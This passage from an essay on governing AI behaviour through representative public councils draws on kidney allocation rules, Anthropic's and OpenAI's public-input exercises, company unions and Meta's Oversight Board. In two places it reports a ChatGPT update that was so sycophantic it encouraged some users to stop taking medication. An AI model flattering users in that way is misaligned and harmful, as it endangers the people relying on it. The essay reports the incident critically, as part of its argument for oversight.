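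Nobody has measured how much diversity is best. Strauss says only that diversity's relationship with democracy "may be curvilinear". Designers therefore can't calculate the right amount, but they can check whether there are at least a few questions that most constituents care about and disagree on.

Differences in status need particular care, because the higher-status group may take control. Coalface workers controlled the British Mineworkers, and truckers tended to control American Teamster locals that also had members in other jobs. On the homework council, the teachers would be more used to committees than the parents, and much more used to them than the pupils. Reserving seats for each group would help, but it would not stop the teachers from doing most of the talking.

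### The American kidney rules

In the United States, a national computer program ranks the patients waiting for each kidney from a deceased donor. Patients, donor families and doctors spent more than a decade rewriting its rules. Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes this process, one of the best-documented cases of people shaping an algorithm that affects them.

The doctors' willingness to share the decision goes back to 1960, as Robinson explains in Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*. Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, had invented a tube that made long-term dialysis possible, but he had only four machines and far more dying patients than he could treat. He thought doctors could judge who would benefit medically but had no special authority to decide who should live. So he and his colleagues set up a committee of local laypeople,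 including a minister, a housewife and a banker, to choose among the eligible patients. The committee closed after a public outcry, partly because it seemed to favour men with jobs and families. The principle survived, though, and after Congress ordered a national matching system in 1984, an official panel recommended that a "broadly representative group" write the criteria.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) now sets them. Its charter, *Article III. Board of Directors* (2004), already gave at least a quarter of the board's seats to transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families when the kidney review was starting. Surgeons and physicians shared the decision but kept the largest part of it, with about half the seats. The federal regulation, eCFR's *The OPTN*, sets the same shares. Under it, patient members should not work for the transplant industry, although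 the board can waive this for up to half of them. Each committee that drafts policy needs only one patient, donor or relative.

The kidney allocation review began in 2003 with public hearings. Robeznieks (2005), in *Organ network reviews kidney allocation policies*, reported that the panel was listening to kidney recipients and to people still waiting. According to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, hundreds of people took part over the next nine years. Four professional societies and three groups for patients and kidney health sent representatives to a forum in St Louis in 2009.

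The first plan was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. This appealed to many doctors, who saw each year of life as equally valuable. But a separate non-profit organisation simulated the plan and found that the share of transplants going to people in their twenties would triple, while the share going to people over 50 would fall by about half. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected at a public forum in Dallas in 2007 that the plan would punish him for looking after his kidneys well enough to put off needing a transplant.

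In his Data & Society talk, Robinson says the network abandoned the plan after that meeting. According to the official record, though, the network was still circulating the idea in September 2008. It said it dropped the idea because of its complexity, since a patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next. Grawe's speech may well have changed minds, but the documents don't show that it decided the outcome.

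The committee then considered matching patients with donors within 15 years of their own age. In 2011 it received advice that this could break the law against age discrimination. It also tried sorting patients and kidneys into five matching bands, but patients in some bands then waited much longer than those in others. By 2012 it had run more than 50 simulations.

The compromise took effect on 4 December 2014. The fifth of adult patients whom doctors expect to live longest after a transplant get priority for the best fifth of kidneys, and the rest are allocated mostly by waiting time. Patients also get credit for time on dialysis before they joined the list, which helps people who had poor access to care. The network projected that the change would add 8,380 years of life annually, and Robinson found that the racial gap in the chance of a transplant narrowed greatly. But *Burden of excess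 mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* suggests that middle-aged recipients may be bearing more than their share of the extra deaths after the change.

The committee spent much of the decade on repeated rounds of proposal, simulation and objection. It also wanted broad agreement because, as Robinson notes, anyone who lost could try the courts or Congress instead. He says people changed their minds as they listened to each other and were "sort of worn down" until they could accept an imperfect result, but he does not claim that the committee reached a consensus. Weimer and Wilk (2019), in *Allocation of Indivisible Life-Saving Goods With Both Intrinsic and Relational Quality*, are more enthusiastic and treat the process as evidence that "stakeholder rulemaking" can combine evidence with values.

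Kidney patients had an advantage over most users of AI because they were about as close to an occupational community as members of the public get. People on dialysis spend about 12 hours a week in a clinic, and some of the activists Robinson interviewed were patients of the doctors who were making the policy. A body for people who share a hospital, a school system or a benefits office might have a similar community, but a body for everyone who uses a chatbot would not.

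Even this constituency had no obvious representative for patients whom hospitals refuse to list, because the patient seats go to people on the waiting list, transplant recipients, donors and families. Hospitals have a reason to refuse patients, since regulators can shut down a transplant centre with poor survival figures. OpenNotes' *JAMA Viewpoint Calls for Greater Transparency in Organ Transplant Selection Committees* (2025) reports criticism that hospitals still exclude patients and families from decisions about whom to list.

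The participants also hardly discussed geography, although where patients lived affected their chances more than any other factor that was not supposed to matter. The boundaries changed only after Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued in 2017 and the courts forced the network to act within days.

Patients had a say in the rules, but that did not give them control over whether anyone followed them. About 1 in 45 transplanted organs of all kinds were allocated outside the official order in 2018, and nearly 1 in 5 by 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* attributes the trend partly to regulators, who began to judge the organisations that collect organs by how many they get transplanted.

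### Signs of a badly drawn constituency

One warning sign is that nobody outside the body can name its members. Many citizens can't name their own legislators, so a low score in a random survey doesn't by itself show a problem. A better test is to ask people who ought to know, such as the organisers of a patients' group or the most active users on a forum. In the factory local, almost anyone on the shop floor could have named an officer. If only the body's staff and the developer's policy team can name members, the constituency probably has no activist core.

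Low participation by the people who matter most is another sign, and weighting the responses cannot fully correct for it. In 2022 the transplant network invited anyone interested to rate the priorities for its next kidney rules. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people responded, of whom 65% were transplant hospital professionals and 10% were patients. According to the report, the overall ratings leaned towards the professionals' views, so it also showed the results with six groups weighted equally. But under that weighting, the four or five respondents from the general public, about 1% of the total, counted as much as about 280 professionals.

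It is also a bad sign if nobody complains when the body makes a mistake. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. People complained online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. Dai and colleagues point out that the problem was unusually easy to spot, because it seemed to affect everyone and gave people funny or shocking examples to post. Complaints about a fault that harms a small group may never spread that way.

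A council could test itself by listing the mistakes it has corrected and noting who found each one. If its own staff found all of them, its constituents may not be watching, or may not know where to write. If most of the complaints came from people with no vote, such as patients writing to a council elected by doctors, the founders were wrong about whom the council should represent.

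## Setting the questions and obliging the developer to reply

A body can represent the right people and still change nothing if the developer decides what to ask it and is free to ignore the answers. Political scientists call the power to decide what gets discussed "agenda control". In the worked example, the council seemed to grow more responsive only because staff items had displaced the subjects on which it disagreed with its constituency.

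Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people how their models should behave and described what they did with the answers. Neither set up a lasting body, but anyone designing one can learn from these exercises, because somebody other than the public made a decision at almost every step between the public's opinions and the model's behaviour.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research lab that looks for ways to give the public a say over new technology, to train an experimental version of its Claude chatbot on rules that members of the American public had proposed and voted on. Anthropic was already using a method called Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the choice between possible responses during training. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective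 Constitutional AI* explains that the method appealed to the lab because anyone who could change the list could steer the model directly.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe each step in *Collective Constitutional AI*. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow balancing by race. The researchers screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because such people had given unusable answers in a pilot. They cite a March 2023 poll in which only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the screening may have excluded a large part of the public.

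According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

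The researchers had started the list with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They thought these made little difference to the outcome. But one of the 21 was "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", and Democracy Technologies, an online magazine, reports that this became one of the two statements that most clearly divided the participants.

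The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They judged "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. That was a fair technical point in 2023, but whether a model should report its users to the police is also a political question, and the participants never got to vote on it.

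The researchers chose among the 275 statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Software grouped the participants by how they had voted and found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group who agree with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second. If 90% of each group agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only 70% of the smaller group do, the score is 0.70, even though about 89% of all participants agree.

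The cut-off was 0.723, so the second of these statements would have failed. The researchers set it by counting the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They did this to make the two documents comparable and to reduce the risk that training would go wrong. But it meant that the public's document could contain only as many ideas as the developer's.

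The process required much more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes it as a kind of majority rule. Two statements were left out even though most participants agreed with them. According to Democracy Technologies, 56% agreed and 25% disagreed that the AI should prioritise marginalised communities, while 58% agreed and 27% disagreed that it should actively address historical injustices. The high threshold protects a smaller group from being outvoted, which is a good reason to use it, but it also filters out the questions on which people disagree. A rule about whether the model should give an opinion on abortion would probably never reach the threshold of 0.723 in either direction, so the developer would still decide.

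Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished document had 75 principles, and about half its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

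Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who chatted with both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability. It also stated facts more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, whereas the other model refused to answer. The public's model refused more often when asked for political opinions.

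These differences match the differences between the documents, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. This is a serious gap, because many bitter disagreements about AI behaviour are about trade-offs. Almost everyone wants a model to be both honest and kind, but people disagree about what it should do when it can't be both.

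Anthropic never released the model to the public, but when it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it credited the project with one new principle, on respect for disability rights. Its current constitution is a different sort of document that emphasizes character and virtue (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The public's one-line instructions could not have carried over unchanged, and it is unclear whether anything in the current text comes from the 1,002 participants.

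### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The same year, it agreed to be the "committed audience" for an exercise in which the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans what mattered most to them in making AI safe and had them rank one another's answers. According to OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the ranking would inform how OpenAI tested its models and decided when to release them.

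Participants were most concerned that people should fully understand AI systems and that there should be enough regulation, and least concerned about too much regulation. The final report printed OpenAI's response, but Democracy Technologies found no specific steps in it, only a commitment to explore public input and pursue research in line with the recommendations.

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that early insights from pilot studies with around 1,000 people "directly informed some modifications", but it did not name the modifications.

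A larger effort followed in August. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, explained the rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer.

The participants never read the Model Spec. To find out whether they agreed with it, OpenAI had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec, then compared its rankings with theirs. The rankings matched about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

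The 80% is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds. It measures agreement with one model's reading of the document, and OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have moved its rankings closer to the public's. If the figure counts pairs of responses, as OpenAI's mention of "pairwise preferences" suggests, it should also be compared with the 50% agreement expected from random rankings.

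OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed things the model missed, for example that participants would want ChatGPT to recognize indirect signs that someone was suicidal. The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who had three options.

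| Decision | OpenAI's stated grounds |
|---|---|
| Adopt | The proposal clarified an existing principle, or the reviewers accepted a change of principle |
| Defer | The subject belonged with work still to come |
| Set aside | The proposal conflicted with a principle, or was not feasible |

The reviewers weighed the participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the participants had no reason to consider. One such risk was that permissive rules could allow mass manipulation. A participant judging a single persuasive political message might see nothing wrong with it, but would not be thinking about a campaign that sends a different message to each of a million voters. The reviewers also asked whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. OpenAI was less likely to change a rule the higher it stood in the Spec's hierarchy, and it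 did not check with the participants that the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

These are sensible considerations, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing which kinds of proposals it turned down and for releasing the data. But the company chose the prompts, wrote the responses, built the tool that measured agreement, interpreted the disagreements and decided what to do about them. Participants had no opportunity to say that it had asked about the wrong things.

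It is also unclear whether public input shaped the Model Spec of October 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published that March, says that public feedback, including "democratic inputs", had led to many changes since the first version. It adds that anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change and that a broad group of staff approves the final text. The October revision reorganised the document around five values, including minimising harm and supporting human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models must use judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, by the company's own description, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries.

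Mowshowitz found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, but objected that OpenAI had classed "love humanity" and "be curious" as style guidance and downgraded them. A representative body might have had views on this change. Someone who took part in the 2025 survey would find it very hard to tell which of their answers, if any, had survived in the new version.

### Farrell's objection

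The political scientist Henry Farrell thought in 2023 that OpenAI's grants were based on the wrong idea of democracy. In *There's a model for democratizing AI*, he points out that OpenAI's call for proposals described the experiments as not meant, at least for now, to bind the company. OpenAI suggested questions such as when an AI system should criticise public figures and how it should present disputed views. Farrell objects that the company wanted non-binding advice on questions that it would rather not answer itself and that did not threaten its profits. It did not offer the public a vote on how to share the money that AI makes.

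He also objects to treating the public as separate individuals whose opinions only need collecting. Most people don't have a settled view on AI policy, because they have had no reason to work one out. Unions, parties and campaign groups help their members understand their interests and then fight for them. His model is SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, which went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how film studios could use AI copies of its members. He suspected that this victory would do more to democratise AI than any number of OpenAI competitions.

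Divya Siddarth, a founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, has given the best reply, though she was not answering Farrell directly. She told Democracy Technologies that her group started with the companies because they were making the important decisions. It took no money from them and kept editorial control of the consultations. It aimed to show quickly that public input was possible, so that it could later become normal or even compulsory. If the group had spent ten years designing a perfect process, the companies would have decided alone in the meantime.

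The evidence partly supports her. Her group's open question in 2023 let people ask for more regulation, which could work against OpenAI's interests, and the 2025 survey covered sexual content, which affects what the company can sell. Farrell acknowledges that his model is limited because a union fights for its own members, whose interests may conflict with other people's. Most chatbot users, unlike the actors, also have no organisation to bargain for them.

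So far, though, Farrell has been right to doubt that the advice would ever bind anyone. Siddarth was arguing about first steps, but three years later OpenAI's staff still approve every change to the Spec. A founder who accepts an advisory role for the body should get the developer to agree in writing, before the first meeting, on when and how its powers will grow.

### Who may add items

The simplest protection against agenda control is to let several groups add items without one another's permission. The developer needs to be able to ask questions, since it knows what it has to decide next. A fairly small share of the members, such as a quarter, should also be able to add an item, because a majority that can block an item will seldom have to defend its position on it. Constituents could add items by petition. On a council with 60,000 constituents, 600 signatures might be a reasonable threshold,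 provided petitioners can reach other constituents without going through the staff.

Each group also needs reserved time. If the developer sends 40 urgent questions a year to a council that can handle 50, members and petitioners must share the remaining ten. A charter could cap the developer's questions at a third of the total and let it exceed the cap only with the members' consent.

The wording of a question can settle much of the answer. If a developer asks, "How should the model explain that it won't write political adverts?", members can discuss tone without ever discussing whether the model should refuse. Ready-made answers have a similar effect, as they may have done in OpenAI's survey, where participants ranked four responses and could not reject the choice of prompt. Members should be able to rewrite any question before they vote on it.

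Moderators will still have to remove duplicates and abuse, and they can also remove items they find inconvenient. The body should publish every item they remove, except abuse and private information, with the reason. Under that rule, "The AI should report illegal activity" would have appeared on a public list marked "irrelevant", and people could have objected to its removal.

A body's remit also limits what it can discuss, and most proposals confine it to the model's behaviour. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list many earlier decisions in which the public has a stake, including whether to build a system for a particular purpose, what data to collect and what to train it to aim for. By the time a body is discussing how an AI tool should talk to benefit claimants, somebody has already decided that claimants will deal with one.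 Bachmann and colleagues also want the public to help decide how much weight each group's views get at each stage, so that nobody can override the result with a technical argument. They suggest a deliberative council with expert advisers for this.

### Which tasks suit a public body

Members of the public can answer some of these questions better than others. Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. Assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether an institution behaved properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. They are too slow to choose the response in an emergency, but they can set limits in advance on what officials may do.

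The ChatGPT update of April 2025 encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. A council could have decided a year earlier that a model must never encourage anyone to stop prescribed treatment, and that if a version did, the company must withdraw it within a day or two of finding out. Afterwards, the council could have asked when staff first noticed the problem and why the update had passed its tests. But a council that meets once a month could not have worked out quickly enough which part of the training had caused the problem.

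This division is a problem because a review depends on the diagnosis. If the developer investigates its own mistake, the council will have to judge the company's conduct from the company's own account, without being able to check it. A council that reviews past conduct therefore needs the right to commission an outside expert, and the expert needs access to the developer's records.

A public body that reviews past conduct can also examine matters that affect profits. For example, the Model Spec includes a commitment that OpenAI will not intend to optimise responses for revenue or time spent on the site when this doesn't benefit the user. The council can check whether a company has kept such a promise without making new policy, and a company that published the promise has little reason to object to being asked about it.

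### From advice to a binding vote

A developer's obligations to the body can range from nothing at all to carrying out its decisions.

| Power of the body | What the developer must do | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | The developer ignores the recommendation without saying so |
| Duty to reply | Answer in writing by a deadline, with reasons | The reply is polite and empty |
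| Right to pause | Stop offering a feature until it passes an agreed test | Nobody wrote a test for the feature that causes the harm |
| Adoption unless vetoed | Carry out the recommendation unless a published ground for refusal applies | The grounds are so broad that refusal becomes routine |
| Binding vote | Carry out the decision if it is legal, feasible and within the remit | The developer narrows the remit or tries to influence who sits on the body |

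The last two correspond to levels 2 and 3 of the Democracy Levels scale. Level 1 covers both plain advice and advice with a duty to reply, but the difference matters to a council. With plain advice, a member who wants to know what happened to last year's recommendation has to ask somebody at the company. If the company has to reply, she can compare its reasons with what it later does, and so can a journalist or a rival candidate for her seat.

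A duty to reply does not force the developer to change anything. The council can question the developer and judge its answers, but publicity is its only reward or punishment. Nobody has tested how much difference such a duty makes to an AI developer, so its main advantage is that it takes few resources and is hard to refuse in public.

A council's power can vary by subject. OpenAI's Spec separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users and the businesses that build on its models can change. The right to a binding vote on defaults would be the easiest to win, because anyone who dislikes the result can change the setting. Binding votes on hard rules about weapons or catastrophic risk would be much harder to win, and the case against them is stronger, since a mistake could be disastrous and some of the evidence is secret. But a council that can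 vote only on defaults fits Farrell's description rather well, so the developer's duty to reply should cover every subject, including advertising and pricing.

### A sample reply rule

A vague promise to "consider" recommendations gives a developer plenty of room. The following rule is meant to leave less.

1. The developer replies in writing within 60 days to every recommendation that the body adopts, and to any that a third of its members support.
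2. Each reply begins with one of four words or phrases: adopted, adopted in part, deferred, or refused.
3. If the developer adopts a recommendation, it quotes the old and new wording of its behaviour document and gives the date on which the change reaches users. It also states whether it had already planned the change.
4. If it defers a recommendation, it names a date within six months on which it will decide. It may defer each recommendation only once.
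5. If it refuses, it gives its reasons and evidence, and describes any version that it would accept. If it cannot publish some of the evidence, it shows that evidence to an expert whom the body has chosen.
6. The body publishes the reply in full and votes on whether it answers the recommendation. If the body votes no, the executive responsible for the behaviour document answers questions in public within 30 days.
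7. If the developer misses a deadline, a recommendation about a default takes effect until the developer replies.

The deadline is 60 days because these documents change quickly. OpenAI usually writes its Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a reply that took a year might concern a rule that no longer existed. Deferral is limited because the developer could otherwise use it to avoid saying no. A third of the members can demand a reply, so a chair with a majority can't protect the developer from an awkward question.

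Requiring the developer to reply to each recommendation creates a reasonable amount of work. If a council adopted 50 recommendations a year, the developer would have to write about one reply a week, and dozens of OpenAI's staff already contribute text to the Spec. A council could still abuse the rule by splitting one recommendation into 20. It would also be a bad sign if the replies began to repeat the same paragraph.

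Developers are more likely to strike out the seventh clause than any other, because it is the only one that penalizes them for not replying. If they remove it, the body should at least publish how many days late each reply is.

### A public log of recommendations

Replies are of little use if nobody can find them two years later or tell whether the developer did what it promised. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger, a permanent record that links public contributions to changes in an AI system. Mushkani examined the public documents of four urban planning projects that had involved residents in building AI tools. No project explained the links between contributions and changes in enough detail for an outsider to check, and only one stated what it paid people. Mushkani had worked on three of the four, so the finding is unlikely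 to stem from hostility towards the projects.

The ledger connects each contribution to a change and each change to a test. In Mushkani's example, people at a workshop notice that an image generator keeps drawing a waterfront promenade without a continuous path for wheelchairs. An organiser records their complaint, the terms on which they agreed to its use, and what they were paid. The engineers change the tool's instructions and link the change to the complaint. They also save a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the participants wrote. Someone repeats this test on each new version of the tool. If a new version leaves out the path, the residents' representative can issue a "capability voucher", which pauses the feature until the tool passes.

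A council's decision binds only those who have agreed to follow it. A city that buys an AI tool can promise to stop using it, but can't make the developer withdraw it everywhere else. For that, the council would need the developer to accept the same terms by contract.

Here is how four entries might look for a council that writes rules on how a model discusses politics. The entries are invented.

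| No. | Recommendation | Proposed by | Vote | Developer's reply | Latest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | When asked about abortion, set out the main positions before giving any opinion | 640 constituents | 18–6 | Adopted on day 41 | Passed 47 of 50 prompts in March, 29 in June |
| 32 | Refuse to write messages that exploit a named voter's fears | A member | 21–3 | Adopted in part on day 58, for bulk messages only | Passed 44 of 50 |
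| 33 | Publish how often the model declines political questions in each country | 1,150 constituents | 22–2 | Deferred on day 60 to 1 September, for a privacy check | None yet |
| 34 | Show no adverts beside answers about elections | 900 constituents | 14–10 | Refused on day 59 for "commercial reasons" | None |

Entry 31 shows why the tests matter. The developer kept its promise in March, but a new model released in the spring did not follow the rule reliably. The behaviour document had not changed, so someone who read only the document would have thought the recommendation was still in force. The reply to entry 34 breaks the sample rule because it gives "commercial reasons" without evidence or a version of the recommendation that the developer would accept.

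Somebody other than the developer should keep the log. Mushkani suggests that each entry include a code calculated from its own contents, and preferably from the previous entry as well, so that anyone can detect later edits. A developer could still leave things out or link only the contributions that suit it. It could also credit the public with a change it had already planned, which is why the sample rule includes a question about existing plans. Having the council's representative sign each entry would make both tricks harder.

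The log could also harm participants, because, as Mushkani warns, someone could use such records to track them and penalise dissent. For a council, a searchable list of everyone who has signed a petition against the chair would discourage people from opposing her, so the public version should give the number of signatories but not their names. Mushkani also proposes credits for people whose tests catch later faults, which could tempt some to submit many trivial tests.

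Mushkani checked that the records could be put into a standard format, but nobody has reported running the ledger over several years in a working public service. The log above could start as a spreadsheet, though, and after a year or two it would allow some useful comparisons, especially between recommendations that cost the developer money and those that did not. If the company adopted 30 of 35 changes to the model's tone but none of 15 that affected advertising, data collection or release dates, the council would have good grounds for asking to renegotiate its powers.

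## Founding, funding and staffing the body

When a council asks an AI developer for more power, that developer may also have picked the council's first members and be paying its staff. The closest precedent in labour history for a council founded by an AI developer is the company union, a body for employee representation that the employer sets up, pays for or controls. American employers set up many of these in the early twentieth century and called them employee representation plans. "Company union" was the trade unionists' term.

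### The employee representation plans

One of the most influential plans began at Colorado Fuel and Iron, a mining and steel company that the Rockefeller family controlled. In April 1914, during a long strike, militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of strikers' families at Ludlow, and about 20 people died, 11 of them children. The company still refused to recognise the miners' union. In 1915 it introduced a plan under which workers elected representatives by secret ballot. The representatives met managers in joint committees on matters such as safety, housing and disputes, and the company paid them for their time.

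The idea spread during the First World War. According to *Employee Representation Movement*, the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes, provided for shop committees in more than 125 of its awards. Many of those committees disappeared when the plants closed at the armistice and reopened for private business. But a wave of strikes after the war gave employers their own reasons to set up such bodies. Hagley, a business history library in Delaware, counts more than 800 employers that adopted a company union between 1919 and 1932.

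Dunn (1935), in *Company Unions Today*, a pamphlet hostile to company unions, writes that employees rarely joined one as they would join a trade union. Instead, the company counted them as "covered". A developer could similarly claim that its council represents 500 million users, even if nearly all of them have never heard of it.

Some plans did benefit employees. NCEO's *The Surprising History of Democratic Management a Century Ago*, from an American group that promotes employee ownership, describes a company whose two representative boards could see all its financial records. The boards changed wages and hours, and set up a pension scheme, unemployment insurance and one of the earliest forms of profit sharing. The economist Bruce Kaufman describes a modest revival of interest in such cases among historians, one of whom, Daniel Nelson, judged that bodies such as Goodyear's Industrial Assembly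 had served employees' interests. However, the favourable evidence comes mostly from the leading employers of the 1920s, who were probably much better than average.

Benefits also don't show that the representatives had any power, since an employer may grant a pension to keep a union out. *Employes' Representation in Steel Works*, a Russell Sage Foundation study, therefore judged a plan much more by the workers' share in decisions than by their wages. In the Colorado mines, the 1915 agreement tied pay changes to those in competing coalfields, so the elected representatives had little to do with pay, which miners cared about most.

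*The Employee Representation Plan Movement in the United States*, which draws on company archives, argues that managers also hoped employee representation plans would make big business look legitimate to the wider public. An AI council could serve the same purpose without changing any behaviour document, because a regulator or a journalist may be satisfied to learn that the council exists.

Employers sometimes lost control of the bodies they had founded. The historian Sanford Jacoby describes how companies rushed to set up new representation plans after a 1933 law promised workers the right to organise. Hogler (1999), in *Changing forms of workplace representation*, explains that employers used these plans as substitutes for unions, but that the plan at United States Steel became the means of unionising the company. Representatives from different mills got to know one another and found that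 local managers could not settle the questions that mattered. Many of them joined a new steelworkers' union in 1936, and the company recognised it the following March. The plan had given them paid time to meet and practice in arguing with managers, and they brought that experience to the union.

### The ban and the Electromation ruling

Senator Robert Wagner thought that workers could not bargain freely while the employer controlled the body that spoke for them. His National Labor Relations Act of 1935, in what is now section 8(a)(2), forbids an employer to dominate a labour organisation, interfere in forming or running it, or "contribute financial or other support" to it. Employers may still let workers confer with them during working hours without losing pay. The Act's definition of a labour organisation includes any committee of employees that deals with the employer about grievances,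 pay, hours or working conditions. Jacoby notes that few company unions survived until the 1940s.

The ban applies even when workers like the body. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld an order to disband an employees' committee at the Newport News shipyard in Virginia. The company pointed out that there had been no serious disputes and that employees had voted to keep the committee. The Court held that this was no defence, because the company's part in shaping the committee could itself stop workers from choosing freely. The committee might well have passed Strauss's test of responsiveness, but Congress had decided to judge such bodies by who controlled them.

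The best-known modern case concerned Electromation, a maker of electrical parts in Elkhart, Indiana, with about 200 employees and no union. The company was losing money, and at the end of 1988 it replaced the next year's pay rises with lump sums and changed its attendance policy. Sixty-eight employees signed a letter of protest. In response, managers set up five "action committees" on subjects such as absenteeism, the smoking ban and attendance bonuses. Each had one or two managers and up to six employees, who volunteered on a sign-up sheet. One committee drafted a new bonus scheme, then drafted a cheaper one after the company's controller rejected the first as too expensive. Before the second scheme reached the president, the Teamsters union asked the company to recognise it as the workers' representative.

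In December 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act, ruled that the committees were labour organisations and that Electromation had dominated them. It looked at who had created the committees, who had decided their structure and functions, and whether they could continue without management's approval. Electromation had chosen the subjects, set the number of members, put its own managers on every committee and paid for everything. The agency concluded that the committees gave employees the impression that they and management had settled their disagreements together, when management had controlled both sides.

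Employers objected that the ruling would also end useful cooperation. Nobody on the bonus committee was pretending to be a union, and its second proposal might have left both sides better off. Six nurses and a manager who meet to draw up a fairer rota are also dealing with working conditions. Congress passed a bill in 1996 to allow more of these groups, but President Clinton vetoed it. Hogler wrote in 1999 that Congress still routinely considered such bills. The law is also inconsistent between industries. Delta Air Lines has been able to run a plan much like those of the 1920s because a different statute covers airlines, while the camera company Polaroid had to disband a similar group. NCEO argues that most of the old plans worked well and that the ban ended them.

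Supporters of the ban can reply that it still allows much cooperation. Employers may use suggestion boxes and brainstorming groups, and in a 2001 case about a can factory the agency also allowed committees with real authority to make decisions. An American employer can let a committee of employees make a decision, but can't set up a committee to negotiate with him about it. The timing in Electromation also supports the ban, because the company was offering workers a committee just as some of them were looking for a union. A worker with time for only one might have chosen the committee, which met on paid time.

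The Act protects employees, so it does not stop a developer from founding and funding a council of users. Copying the whole ban would not make sense either, since most users will never pay dues and somebody has to cover the costs. German works councils suggest a better rule. The employer must by law pay their reasonable costs, but the employees elect the members, and the employer can't close a council by refusing to pay. Whether the company can choose to stop paying matters most. The three questions from Electromation are a good test of this for an AI council: who created it, who decides its structure, and who can end it?

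### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is the best-known body that a technology company has founded to review its own decisions. Meta chose the board's four co-chairs, and together they chose the other early members. The board began hearing cases in 2020. Sitting members now select new ones, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them. Meta appointed the first trustees. Under the 2019 charter, nobody can amend the board's rules without Meta's agreement.

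The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Its advice on general policy is not binding, but Meta must reply within 60 days, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta commits additional $13M to keep Oversight Board running through 2028* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75% of them.

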